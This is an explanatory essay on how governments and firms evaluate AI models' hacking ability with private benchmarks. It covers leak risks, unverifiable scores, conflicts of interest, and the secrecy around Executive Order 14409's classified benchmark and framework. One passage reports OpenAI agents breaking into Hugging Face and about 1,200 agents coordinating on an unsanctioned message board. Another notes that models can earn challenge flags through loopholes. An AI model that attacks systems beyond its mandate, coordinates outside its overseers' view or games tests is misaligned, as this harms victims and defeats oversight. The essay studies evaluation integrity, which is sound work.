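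Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model on 23 July, before that deadline. They ran only a "selective set" of cyber evaluations, which they attributed to the specifics of how the model was hosted. They did not say whether they were worried about leaks or had run into a technical limit.

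Their choice of tests would make sense as a precaution in either case. One was ExploitBench, which is already public, so sending it to a hosted model reveals nothing new. The other was AISI's range The Last Ones, which several models had already finished, so leaking it would have done less harm than leaking a newer range.

The institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber score only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's score therefore had a wider margin of error. If the institutes had waited for the weights, they could have used more private tasks, but governments would have had to wait longer for a first estimate of what the model could do.

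AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once the weights were public. Moonshot has since released them, according to TechInformed, under a licence whose special conditions don't apply to internal use. The model is still hard to run because it has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, which would take at least 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. A government institute can afford that more easily than a university group, which may have to use a commercial host and accept the risk that its challenges leak.

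### Reserving tasks for trusted channels

Since no defence works for every model, evaluators can choose challenges based on how they access the model. They can send public tasks anywhere, use replaceable private tasks with providers that offer zero data retention, and keep their most valuable challenges for models they can run themselves or test under a special agreement. ARC Prize does something similar with its two hidden sets. It also limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure, and rarely verifies a system that would send tasks to an API it doesn't trust.

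Keeping a challenge off commercial APIs prevents it from leaking through them, but the evaluator then can't use it to test whether a closed model is ahead of an open-weight one. The problem is worst for anchor tasks, which are reused across editions, because the evaluator has to give them to every model it wants to compare, and a leak would distort the comparisons in several editions.

As a compromise, the evaluator can split its anchor challenges into two groups, sending the first to every provider and the second only through the most trusted channels. Results from models that have attempted both groups show how the groups compare in difficulty. If a new model then does much better on the first group than those results would predict, the evaluator has reason to suspect a leak. It can still use the second group, which remains clean, to test the models it can reach safely.

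## Whether outsiders can trust results from tests they cannot see

Hiding a challenge from developers also prevents outsiders from checking it for faults. When AISI or Irregular publishes a score on a private set, readers have to trust that the tasks worked, that the model solved them in the intended way, and that the evaluator hasn't left out results that would change the conclusion.

### What secrecy hides

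Suppose an institute reports that a model solved 12 of 40 private challenges, or 30%. If five of the 28 failures came from broken challenges that nobody could have solved, the model solved 12 of the 35 working challenges, or 34%. If it instead got four of its 12 flags through loopholes, it showed the intended skill on only eight of the 40, or 20%. Broken challenges lower the score and loopholes raise it, so an outsider who can't see the challenges can't tell whether 30% is too high or too low.

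Outsiders can find faults in a public benchmark. CTF-ABACUS could identify flags that lacked a demonstrated exploit because its researchers had the challenges and the transcripts. With a private set, usually only the evaluator has both.

Difficulty ratings are just as hard to check. An "expert" rating may reflect one author's judgement or the solving times of a few hired testers. Outsiders also can't tell whether the middling scores on Irregular's evasion tests come from weak models or faulty tasks.

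Selective reporting can mislead readers even if every task is sound. An evaluator with five test suites could publish only the three that support its conclusion, or leave out a model that did unexpectedly well. Others may also decide what the evaluator can publish. If the reports that Senator Budd's office raised were correct, CAISI's staff had orders to stop publishing their findings.

### Conflicts of interest

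Irregular's customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests. They can choose which firm to hire next time, so Irregular has a reason to avoid results that would embarrass them. This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that Irregular has skewed a result. The high scores it reported for GPT-6 Astra were consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, which was expensive for OpenAI.

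It is also hard to predict whether such a bias would raise or lower scores. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards would prefer a low score, while one that sells security tools might prefer a high one. Readers therefore can't correct for the conflict of interest by assuming that every paid assessment understates the danger.

Government institutes rely on developers for early access to models, though not for fees. Governments also have their own interests. US policy aims at American dominance in AI, so a low score for a Chinese model suits the US government. The assessment of Kimi K3 is a little more credible because it was done jointly with the UK's AISI, though the UK is a close US ally.

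### How far the usual replies go

An evaluator can publish the number of tasks and runs, the token budget, the tools and the margin of error without revealing the solutions. Readers can then spot unfair comparisons and exaggerated conclusions. In its account of Zero Energy, AISI disclosed a misconfigured router and other conditions that make its main result less impressive. An evaluator that volunteers its mistakes deserves more trust. But readers know about the router only because AISI noticed it, and published methods don't help readers find faults that the evaluator missed.

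**Sample tasks.** A published example shows what an evaluator means by "hard". It is poor evidence about the other tasks, because the evaluator will naturally pick one that works well. A random sample is much better. If a set of n challenges contains b broken ones, the probability that a random sample of s challenges includes at least one of them is:

**P = 1 − C(n − b, s) ÷ C(n, s)**

If four challenges in a set of 40 are broken, a random sample of five has a 43% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 70% for a sample of ten and 95% for a sample of 20, but the reviewer still has to recognise the fault. Publishing a sample of 20 would leave only half the set private, so large samples make sense only if the reviewer keeps them secret.

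Once an evaluator releases its old tasks, outsiders can check nearly everything, but they may be a year too late to affect a decision about a model's release. The evaluator could also have fixed flaws in the tasks in the meantime. If it publishes a cryptographic hash of the whole set before testing, outsiders can later confirm that they have the original version, because a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files. Evaluators may also be more careful if they expect to release their tasks.

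A second evaluator who reruns the same private tasks can catch mistakes in how the first one ran them, but may repeat any errors caused by broken tasks. Testing the same conclusion with different tasks is more informative. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on three separately built private tests: OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Irregular's FrontierCyber and AISI's Zero Energy. Unrelated faults in all three are unlikely to have favoured the same model. This is good evidence that Astra is the better hacker, but it doesn't settle how dangerous Astra is, since its success rates ranged from 38% to 100%.

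A reviewer who sees the tasks, solutions and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement can look for every fault described above. The reviewer also needs the unpublished runs to rule out selective reporting.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two independent evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit about government secrecy, the two groups used about 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The groups published their analysis about six weeks after the incident, on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

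The reviewers were investigating an incident, but an audit of a benchmark could work in much the same way. I think this is the strongest of the replies for tests that have to stay secret, but the public then has to trust the reviewers, and OpenAI chose the ones in this case. Each reviewer could also leak the tasks.

### The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

The US government has gone further towards secrecy than any of the evaluators discussed so far. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier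 model". NIST has only a consulting role.

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. Read strictly, the phrase could mean only the decision about where to put the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This broader reading is plausible because the order names nobody else to make the second decision.

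Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A benchmark that overstates a model's ability may therefore delay the developer by up to a month, while one that understates it may let a dangerous model reach the public without this review. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require an outside audit or a report to Congress.

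Participation is voluntary, and Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. But the government has other ways to apply pressure, so developers may reasonably doubt that the reviews are fully voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

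The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it is well qualified to judge hacking ability, but it also has its own uses for capable models. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the testing programme and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

There are good reasons to classify some details of the tests. The tasks might contain unpatched flaws or copies of government networks, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could try to keep a model just below it. These reasons apply much less to the rules on who takes part, how the review works and who can challenge a result.

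### The dispute over the August framework

Those rules are in a separate document, the voluntary framework required by Section 3(b). The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't say that the framework should be classified. On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been finished on time but would not say what was in it. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

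The next day, sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, restrict its employees' access and log who used them.

Outsiders were unsure why the White House wanted to keep its framework for evaluating AI models secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, suggests the reason may be national security or a wish to avoid outside input. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the secrecy of both the framework and the evaluations. The public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", Ibrahim said in comments republished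 in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

Twenty-eight organisations made a narrower request in a letter of 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts of the framework, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories came from more than one political camp, and included Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, and the consumer group Public Citizen.

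Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public should not trust it blindly. Secret criteria would make it harder to tell a fair decision from a favour or a punishment.

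The lawsuit would do little to address the objection about broken or badly rated tasks, because Protect Democracy says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. If it won everything it asked for, the public might learn who participates and under what rules, but still couldn't check the tests.

Outsiders have obtained very little information so far. In September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful material redacted. Unsurprisingly, the pages showed that two senior technology officials were involved in the discussions.

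On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's index of the records lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access.

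The government objected that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that it had drawn the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal protections for presidential communications, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

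The government cited a national security exemption to FOIA that applies only to properly classified information, but in August the official had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the framework may repeat parts of the classified threshold. If only parts are sensitive, releasing the rest would be natural, but the government said that it could not separate out anything fit for release.

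### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a compromise that would keep the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the evaluation standards. These centres are nonprofits that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

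This would be a form of cleared review. The centres already have secure buildings and staff who understand both AI and cybersecurity, so they could look for broken tasks and loopholes without making the tasks public. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that an extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

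The proposal deals well with conflicts of interest involving developers, but less well with those involving the government. The centres it names already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so a centre that criticised the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its main customer. It would help if the assessors could report their general conclusions to Congress, or if a centre with a different sponsor reviewed some of the work.

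### Less secret designs

NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July with a plan for a neutral third party to test models. The programme keeps its data private but publishes much more about the tests. Outside experts supply the data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified material.

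NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests in the AITE programme, none of which covers hacking. They involve controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials); checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials); and recognising emergencies in images (3,000 trials). NIST publishes a test plan and the scoring metric for each test.

NIST also posts results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it. This guards against selective reporting better than a promise to be fair, because a developer can't submit a model and then hide a poor score. Outsiders still can't check the hidden answers, and a developer can avoid a bad result by not taking part. The programme has few tasks, so NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do equally well on new ones.

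| | Executive Order 14409 | AITE | AISI's Zero Energy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests hacking | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the public can read | The order, but not the tasks, threshold or framework | Test plans, trial counts, metrics and scores | A description of the network, results, costs and known faults |
| Who gets results | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Everyone, for all submitted models | Everyone, for the models AISI reports on |

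AITE would need substantial changes to test hacking. In its current tests, a model receives text and images and is scored on the text it returns, but a hacking agent needs a live target and may take hundreds of actions. A detailed test plan for a cyber range could also reveal part of the attack.

The publication rule would be easier to copy. AISI could promise in advance to publish at least an overall score for every model it tests on a given range, including those that do unexpectedly well or badly. Developers might respond by giving AISI fewer models before release.
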